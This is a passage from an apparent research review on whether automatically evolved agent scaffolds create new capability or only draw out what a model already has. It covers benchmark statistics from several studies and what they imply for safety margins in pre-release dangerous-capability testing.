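| | A-Evolve | 28.1% | 57.7% | 9 | 8 | −2 |
| | GEPA | 29.5% | 53.6% | 6 | 9 | −3 |

The banking tasks left much more room for improvement. AHE and Hyperagents raised reliability by 5.2 to 6.6 points with both scaffolds, gains of about three times the standard error or more. AHE with MiniSWE also raised coverage from 53 tasks to 64. A-Evolve and GEPA made no clear difference to reliability.

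The last column is less encouraging because it shows no overall gain in coverage on the 27 of 97 tasks that the search never used. Across the eight evolved agents, gains and losses on these held-out tasks cancel exactly, so the whole net gain of 32 tasks came from the other 70. AHE with MiniSWE is the exception, since 4 of its net gain of 11 tasks were held out. Of the two successful methods, AHE also improved reliability more on the held-out tasks. Its agents gained about 4 and 5 points, while those from Hyperagents changed by about 0 and 2.

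### How much turnover chance would produce

All sixteen evolved agents solved some tasks that the original agent had failed and failed some that it had solved. Wang and colleagues conclude that evolution redistributes success among tasks. But rerunning an unchanged agent would also produce some gains and losses by chance.

Wang and colleagues compared the first four runs with the last four and found that some of the overall banking results changed direction. They did not compare two sets of runs of the same seed, which would have shown how many tasks are solved in one set but not the other by chance. Their coverage figures allow a rough estimate. When an unchanged agent repeats a set of runs, it newly solves, on average, as many tasks as it would add by doubling the length of the first set. Going from four runs to eight, the seeds newly solved 8 and 6 banking tasks, and 4 and 2 terminal tasks.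 Going from eight to sixteen should add similar numbers, so an unchanged seed should newly solve about that many tasks in a second set of eight runs.

| Benchmark | Expected by chance, in each direction | Average gained | Average lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | about 6 to 8 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| Terminal | about 2 to 4 | 2.9 | 3.5 |

Chance could explain all the gains and losses on the terminal tasks. It could also explain the losses on the banking tasks, but there the evolved agents gained on average two to four more tasks than expected by chance. So there is little evidence that evolution damages the seed's abilities, although a few individual losses look real.

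The two strongest individual results support a real gain. AHE had 15 gains and 4 losses, and Hyperagents with Codex had 11 and 2. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least that good would happen about 1% of the time in either case. It would not be very surprising for chance to produce one such result among sixteen agents, but it would be surprising for it to produce two.

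Other studies confirm that the outcome on a single task can easily change between runs. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) ran an unchanged small coding agent twice on 48 tasks, and 9 outcomes differed. Liu and Han ran two scaffolds twice and looked at the 12 tasks where, in each run, one scaffold succeeded and the other failed. The same scaffold succeeded both times on 5 of these tasks, and the successful scaffold changed on the other 7. When they compared two models instead, the same model succeeded both times on 10 of 15 tasks.

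### Whether more attempts would have been enough

Even a real gain in coverage over eight runs doesn't show that the seed could never solve the additional tasks. The MiniSWE seed was still solving new banking tasks when the experiment ended. Going from two runs to four added 7 tasks, and going from four to eight added 8. If each further doubling added another 7 or 8, the seed would pass AHE's 64 tasks somewhere between 16 and 32 runs. But the growth must slow at some point, and the seed might not solve the same tasks as AHE.

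A direct test would be to run the seed 60 times on each of the 15 tasks that AHE gained. This would cost about $700 at the study's prices, less than the $1,235 spent on the AHE search. If the seed failed all 60 runs on a task, that would suggest its success rate there is no higher than about 5%.

The evolved scaffold is useful to someone running the agent in either case. AHE's agent solved 55 banking tasks at least once in four runs, while the seed needed eight runs to solve 53. Four runs of the evolved agent cost about $3.60 per task and eight runs of the seed about $6.20, so the search would pay for itself after roughly 460 tasks if new tasks gave similar results. Most of the other agents that became more reliable also cost more per run than the seed.

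### New knowledge or better bookkeeping

In banking, an evolved scaffold could plausibly supply knowledge the model lacks. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which used the same tasks, describes such knowledge as decisive because the agent isn't told the bank's policies in advance. A search could in principle write those policies into the scaffold.

To see what had changed, Wang and colleagues examined 22 cases in which an agent's success count on one task rose or fell sharply. For each, they compared a failed run with a successful one.

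| Main difference between the runs | Success rose | Success fell |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting files and doing steps in the right order | 7 | 1 |
| Getting details such as dates and characters exactly right | 1 | 4 |
| Finishing everything and handing it over | 2 | 3 |
| Finding tools and recovering from tool errors | 2 | 1 |
| Debugging a program | 1 | 0 |

These gains come mostly from handling routine details correctly. In one banking task, the seed replaced a customer's card and disputed a charge first, which blocked the credit limit increase the customer also wanted. The evolved agent did the increase first, and successes rose from one in eight to four in eight. In a terminal task that called for a single source file, the seed left test programs beside it. The evolved agent removed them, and successes rose from one to eight. The losses are similar. One evolved agent opened a checking account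 for a customer but not the savings account the customer had also asked for.

In four of the five improvements that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, the seed had already succeeded at least once. The exception was the damaged database, where the evolved agent succeeded by making a copy first. These cases are only illustrations, because the team chose the largest changes and compared one pair of runs for each.

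### Testing the changes one at a time

Adding only part of an evolved scaffold to the seed gives stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues did this for eight of the sixteen agents, dividing the changes in each into two groups. AHE's banking agent for MiniSWE had a new display for tool output and new prompts. Adding only the display left coverage at 53.6%, about where it had started. Coverage rose to 64.9% with only the prompts, a gain of 10 of the 11 tasks that the full agent gained overall.

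The largest coverage gain among the sixteen evolved agents came almost entirely from written instructions. The instructions were to trust live account data over general documents, take one action at a time and look at the result, never invent facts, and treat a task as complete only when the required change has actually happened. Wang and colleagues describe them as being about how to work and containing no banking policy. GPT-5.4 could presumably do all of these things already, so this is a good example of elicitation.

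General advice was not enough, however. When the team gave the seeds a short reminder to inspect the tools, verify the result and finish every item, reliability on the banking tasks rose by 0.4 points with MiniSWE and fell by 1.7 with Codex. Fifteen of the sixteen groups of changes did better than the matching reminder. The searches evidently used the failed runs to identify which precautions this model needed on these tasks.

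A few instructions contained new information, but it was about the benchmark. Hyperagents gave the Codex agent a page on how to write tool arguments, including the order of the fields and the space after each comma. GPT-5.4 very probably lacked these details beforehand. The page was part of a group of skills that, added to the seed alone, raised coverage on the banking tasks to 72.2%, the highest in the study for those tasks.

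The full agent from that search covered only 66.0%, because the gains from useful changes don't always add up. In both banking agents from Hyperagents, the combined gain in reliability was more than 6 points smaller than the sum of the two separate gains, and this is unlikely to be chance. The two groups of changes may have fixed some of the same failures. On the terminal tasks, the full agent was more reliable than an agent with either group alone in all four cases, though often by a margin that could be noise.

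### A similar result on AppWorld

In *Learning from Research*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) describe a system that reads recent research papers, turns promising techniques into code, and tests combinations of them. If new knowledge could let an agent do more than its model can, this system would be likely to show it. The researchers used it to evolve a scaffold for Qwen3.5-27B on AppWorld, the set of simulated apps, and ran the seed and evolved agents three times on 585 held-out tasks.

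The evolved agent succeeded more often than the seed on 221 tasks and less often on 57. The seed had already solved 162 of the 221 (73%) in one or two of its three attempts, and had failed the other 59 all three times. Yang and colleagues conclude that evolution improved coverage as well as reliability.

Fewer format errors explain most of the new coverage. In the paper's own study of the failures, at least one of the seed's failed runs had an invalid response format in 54 of the 59 newly solved tasks. This nearly always meant that the agent gave an answer when the task called for none. GLM-5 had the same problem on AppWorld until it wrote a rule against it. Across all runs, these format errors fell from 492 to 206, while runs that violated a task condition fell only from 91 to 89 and runs with incomplete information from 77 to 70. The scaffold mostly helped Qwen3.5-27B get credit for work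 it could already do, and most of the harder failures remained.

### Other benchmarks

Wang and colleagues also ran all sixteen evolved agents, unchanged, on benchmarks not used in the search. They tested the eight banking agents on customer service tasks for shops, airlines and telecoms. The seeds already covered over 96% of these tasks. Coverage fell for seven of the eight evolved agents, by at most one point. Reliability rose by 0.8 to 2.7 points for the four MiniSWE agents and fell for three of the four Codex agents.

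The terminal agents were moved to DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, where coverage rose for seven of the eight. AHE with Codex gained the most, from 87 tasks to 96, but its reliability stayed at 45%, so it solved other tasks less consistently. All four MiniSWE agents became slightly less reliable.

DeepSWE offers the best evidence in this study for new capability, because the elicitation reading predicts the opposite pattern, but the evidence is not strong. All four Codex agents are compared with the same eight runs of the seed, so if those runs were unlucky, all four will seem to have gained. An agent that varies its approach more from run to run will also solve more tasks at least once without becoming better at any of them. Nobody has examined the nine extra tasks to see what made the difference.

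### The best agent is often not the best parent

When a search stops improving, it may have reached the model's limit or it may be building on the wrong agents. To distinguish these explanations, Wang and colleagues took the four evolved agents for each combination of benchmark and scaffold and used the same procedure to produce three new versions of each agent. In all four combinations, the agent that scored highest on held-out tasks was not the one whose new versions improved most.

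This agrees with the Huxley-Gödel Machine study's finding that an agent's score is only weakly linked to its descendants' scores, but it adds little evidence. Even if scores were unrelated to which agent makes the best parent, the highest-scoring agent and the best parent would differ in all four groups about a third of the time. The measure also subtracts the parent's own score, so a parent that scored well by luck will seem to have worse offspring. The search methods' rules for choosing parents picked the best one less often than random choice did on the banking tasks, and about twice as often as random choice did on the terminal tasks.

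In this experiment, new versions of the best parent among the Codex banking agents scored an average of 19.6 points higher than that parent on the 27 held-out tasks. The four possible parents had all scored at worst about 2 points below the seed on those tasks, so the new versions must have beaten the seed by roughly 18 points or more on average. The best held-out gain from any of the sixteen full searches was about 8 points. Wang and colleagues don't explain the jump, but it suggests that GPT-5.4 could do considerably more on these tasks than the 20-round searches had brought out.

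The team also tested a stricter rule for keeping new versions, which required a higher score and few losses on individual tasks. This rule kept the best available version in only 6 of 16 cases, while the original rules kept it in 15. The stricter rule used two runs per task, so many of the losses it counted were probably due to chance.

Wang and colleagues used these findings to build Audit-Guided Evolution, which modifies A-Evolve to base its diagnoses on observed behaviour, make coherent changes, and break ties in favour of agents that lose fewer tasks or cost less. The new method had the highest reliability in all four settings, 3.5 to 7.9 points above the seed. On the banking tasks it covered 66.0% with MiniSWE, level with AHE, and 67.0% with Codex. They designed it after studying results on these two benchmarks, so its lead may be smaller on others.

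## What the question means for testing a model before release

Before releasing a new model, AI developers test whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, some developers specify in advance which capabilities would be dangerous, then use the test results to inform decisions about developing or releasing the model. In one kind of test, novices work through a simulated weapons project with and without the model, and testers measure how much the model raises the novices' success rate.

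Testers have to choose a scaffold, but users will later run the model in others. If better scaffolds only elicit what a model already has, a thorough test before release can establish an upper limit on what anyone will get from the model later. If scaffolds create capability, a model that was below a danger threshold on release day could cross it a year later without retraining.

### A 40% threshold and two scaffolds

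Suppose a developer has decided to add safeguards to any model that solves at least 40% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 20% in the Darwin Gödel Machine's seed scaffold and 50% in its evolved one. The developer would release the model as it is after the first result and add safeguards after the second. The same thing could happen with a test of dangerous abilities, though SWE-bench Verified isn't one.

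The difference is too large to be due to chance. On 200 tasks, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 14% to 26% for a score of 20% and 43% to 57% for a score of 50%. Running more tasks in the seed scaffold would only have made the developer more confident in the wrong decision.

The developer could leave a margin by adding safeguards at some score below 40%. To catch this model in the seed scaffold, the margin would have to be at least 20 points. In a good scaffold, a margin that large would often trigger safeguards for models that could never reach 40%, so the right margin depends on the scaffold. The same model scored 49% in Anthropic's own scaffold, so a tester who used that scaffold would have needed no margin.

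Repeated runs can show how much room a model has to improve by becoming more reliable. For example, two models could both average 20% on 100 tasks. Model A solves 20 tasks every time and never solves the rest. Model B solves 10 tasks every time and each of another 50 in a fifth of its runs. After ten runs per task, Model A has still solved only 20% of the tasks at least once, while Model B has solved about 55%. Model B needs a larger margin because it could cross the threshold just by solving those tasks more reliably.

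But high coverage is only a warning sign. Low coverage doesn't prove that a model is safe, because some obstacles recur on every run, like the long outputs that kept cutting short GPT-5.6 Sol's work on BrowseComp-Plus.

### How developers allow for later improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI says it tests for "the full extent of model capabilities" before it deploys a model. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company plans to combine cheap, frequent tests with rarer and more rigorous ones.

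The Critical level for cybersecurity includes a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Testing the model without tools, or with poor ones, therefore can't show that it is below this level.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, addresses scaffolds directly. Because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving, OpenAI treats the result of any one-time test as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in use. It also applies "appropriate safety margins", but the framework doesn't give their size. In some cases, OpenAI has had no direct evidence that a model crossed a threshold but has treated it as having done so because it couldn't rule that out.

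That last practice makes a margin less important, since the developer has to act on its doubts. How much it helps depends on what evidence OpenAI accepts for ruling out a capability. A low score in one scaffold shouldn't be enough if it gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI also records foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. A much better scaffold could be one such condition, and would be a good reason to test again.

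Anthropic has used a similarly open-ended margin. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model with existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If the model had crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to add stronger safeguards and test again to check that the model didn't need even stronger ones.

Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026. AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports, External Review* describes the change as a response to growing uncertainty about when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic now publishes reports on its models' capabilities and risks every three to six months. Each report is a chance to consider new scaffolds, but it need not include new tests of every older model.

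Outside reviewers have criticised how little developers disclose about how they allow for improvements made after training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's explanation a score of 25%. That developer says it may test more often, or lower the score that triggers an alert, if progress suggests that its "safety buffer" is too small. The reviewers wanted to know which improvements it had considered and how it had forecast their effects. They said the problem is greater with reasoning models, which can often do more when given more computation per task.

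### How METR and Epoch AI choose scaffolds

The most direct evidence on whether an evaluator's scaffolds are good enough comes from *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need.

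METR mostly uses two scaffolds of its own. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe has the model plan before every action, propose several options, rate them and carry out the best one. Critics suspected that Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had put much more effort into, would give longer time horizons.

METR found no statistically significant difference between Claude Code and ReAct with Claude Opus 4.5, or between Codex and Triframe with GPT-5. When it resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million tokens to 32 million barely changed the time horizon.

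The result covers two models, and the commercial scaffolds are mostly designed for people who check in on the agent's work, while METR's tasks involve no human help. GPT-5 often ended a run in Codex by offering to do more, though no user was there to reply. METR thinks small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, could make these agents moderately better. The comparison also didn't include a search for scaffolds suited to METR's tasks, so it doesn't show how much such a search would improve performance.

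In preliminary measurements of METR's own scaffolds, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. Trying both is an easy precaution, but more thorough tuning takes time. Starace (2026) notes in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two models in its main study of time horizons, and less on the others. METR describes the resulting figures as reasonable lower bounds.

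METR has allowed for later progress by judging near-future risks as well as present ones. After testing GPT-5, it concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose the risks it was studying. It later judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be one of these low-risk increments, and estimated that model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of the range is more than twice the central estimate, so a safety margin must cover a large measurement error as well as any gains from better scaffolds.

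A model's old scores may need updating when the test setup improves, even if the model hasn't changed. In February 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, made a major upgrade to its scaffold, test environments and token limits. When it retested key models, their scores rose significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Because all three parts changed together, the increase can't be credited to the scaffold alone. Epoch AI now leaves the older results out of its default chart.

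### Limits set before a model is finished

Developers have also discussed limits based on a measurement made much earlier. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. A developer would cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

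One drawback of a limit on loss is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them and scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound, and wants developers to measure capabilities after training as well.

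The argument concerns reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, so it isn't evidence about what scaffolds can do. Testers can also account for the effects of reinforcement learning by testing the finished model, because that training is over by then, but they can't test the model with scaffolds that nobody has written yet.

Even scores for finished models depend on the setup. On the same index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. But 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, points out that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configurations. That difference could account for some of the three-point gap.

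### The argument that a margin is enough

Supporters of model-level thresholds can point out that good scaffolds tend to reach similar scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine both ended with scores close to those of human-written scaffolds, and METR found no benefit from the leading commercial scaffolds. A tester who starts with a good scaffold has probably seen most of what a search for better ones would find.

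Testers can also anticipate some of the gains from later scaffolds by testing at high reasoning effort and with many attempts. Higher effort gave GPT-6 Astra most of what an evolved scaffold had added at low effort. On familiar work such as bug fixing, the remaining gains also tend to shrink as models get stronger.

Imported capability is a smaller problem than it appears, because a strong model that writes a dangerous program for a weaker one already contains the necessary knowledge. The strong model's developer should have found that knowledge in testing, provided the tests covered writing such programs as well as doing the task directly.

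It is harder to say how large the margin should be. Starace cites a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. A developer that had tested the model in Anthropic's scaffold, where it scored 49%, and allowed 10 points for later improvement would have expected at most 59%. Some of the difference may come from extra attempts at each task, but users can make extra attempts too.

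### The argument that the margin is unknown

Critics can reply that a poor scaffold may hide much of a strong model's ability. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. The scaffolds were a basic ReAct loop, one that wrote a plan before acting, and one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. He had predicted that the strongest models would depend least on the scaffold.

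The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds on the harder questions. A software fault stopped some of the Claude models' runs, so their gaps depend on whether those runs count as failures.

| Model | Stopped runs count as failures | Stopped runs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 17 |
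| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The prediction failed because Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model in the study, had the largest gap once the stopped runs were left out. If the fault mostly affected difficult questions, the true gap for Opus is between 14 and 28 points. GPT-5.5's 6-point gap means less, because the best of three scores will usually beat the worst by a few points by chance.

The experiment has two other weaknesses. ReAct had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so some of the gap may come from the tool. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning modes, and a planning scaffold may help most when the model isn't already planning. Developers that test with reasoning on would probably see smaller gaps. Still, an evaluator who used only ReAct in this experiment would have badly underestimated Opus 4.7.

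Long tasks make the margin harder to estimate because small improvements at each step multiply. An example is a task made of independent steps that must all succeed, where a better scaffold raises the success rate per step from 99% to 99.5%.

| Steps in the task | 99% per step | 99.5% per step | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 5 |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 24 |
| 300 | 5% | 22% | 17 |

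This scaffold's gain on 100-step tasks is 24 points, far more than the 5-point margin a developer might think generous after measuring it on ten-step tasks. The time horizon would double, from about 69 steps to 138. Real agents can notice and correct their mistakes, so the numbers will differ, but a developer still can't assume that a margin based on short tests will hold for long ones.

Better proposers may also become available after a model's release. A user could then ask a newer model to write a scaffold for the older one, which the older model's developer couldn't have tried during testing. Tests of the newer model offer some protection, but only if its developer ran them and acted on the results. If the older model's weights are public, its developer can't withdraw it.

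Developers are also losing some of the tests that could put an upper limit on a model's abilities. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that companies justify releases partly by showing that a model's risk is below some bound. Once a model solves nearly everything in a benchmark, the score no longer shows what the model can't do. Testers then need longer and harder tasks, where the effect of a better scaffold is least certain.

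### Measuring the margin

A fixed margin is easiest to justify when developers already know the tasks well and test the model in a scaffold that suits it. It is hard to justify for unfamiliar or very long tasks, and for any test in a plain scaffold that nobody has tried to improve. The size of the margin matters too much to leave to judgement when testers could measure part of it.

Testers could run a scaffold search on the danger test itself before release. The searches in *Beneath the Surface* cost no more than a few thousand dollars each, although searches on long tasks could cost far more. Such searches are unreliable evidence of general improvement because the winning scaffold may have overfitted the test or scored well by chance. This is less of a concern here because both problems raise the score, which errs on the side of caution. Testers would still need to remove fixed answers and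 other shortcuts, or a model could appear dangerous because its scaffold contained the test's answers.

If a scaffold search raised a model's score from 20% to 50%, the developer would know that the first score was useless as an upper limit on what the model can do. If several searches with strong proposers added only a few points to a good scaffold's score, a modest margin above that score would be easier to defend. That result would still depend on the proposers available at the time, so a much stronger proposer would be a reason to repeat the search on models already in use.
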